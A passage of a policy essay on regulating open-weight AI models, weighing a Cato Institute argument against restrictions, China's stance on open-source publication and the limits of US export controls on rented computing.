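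The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are a greater danger at present than open models, because restrictions would hold back innovation and give officials more control over access to information. Supporters of limits can answer that releasing a dangerous model is irreversible, unlike a bad rule, which a government can repeal. That answer is strongest for capabilities that no open model has yet, and much weaker for engineering help that people can already get from GLM-5.3.

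No country can control access to open-weight models alone, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China hasn't decided how much freedom to give these companies. In July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. In the United States, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing is one possible chokepoint, because the largest open models need more memory than most people's computers have. Each time better compression or a new inference engine lets such a model run on a personal computer, controls on rented computing cover a smaller share of the people who can use it.
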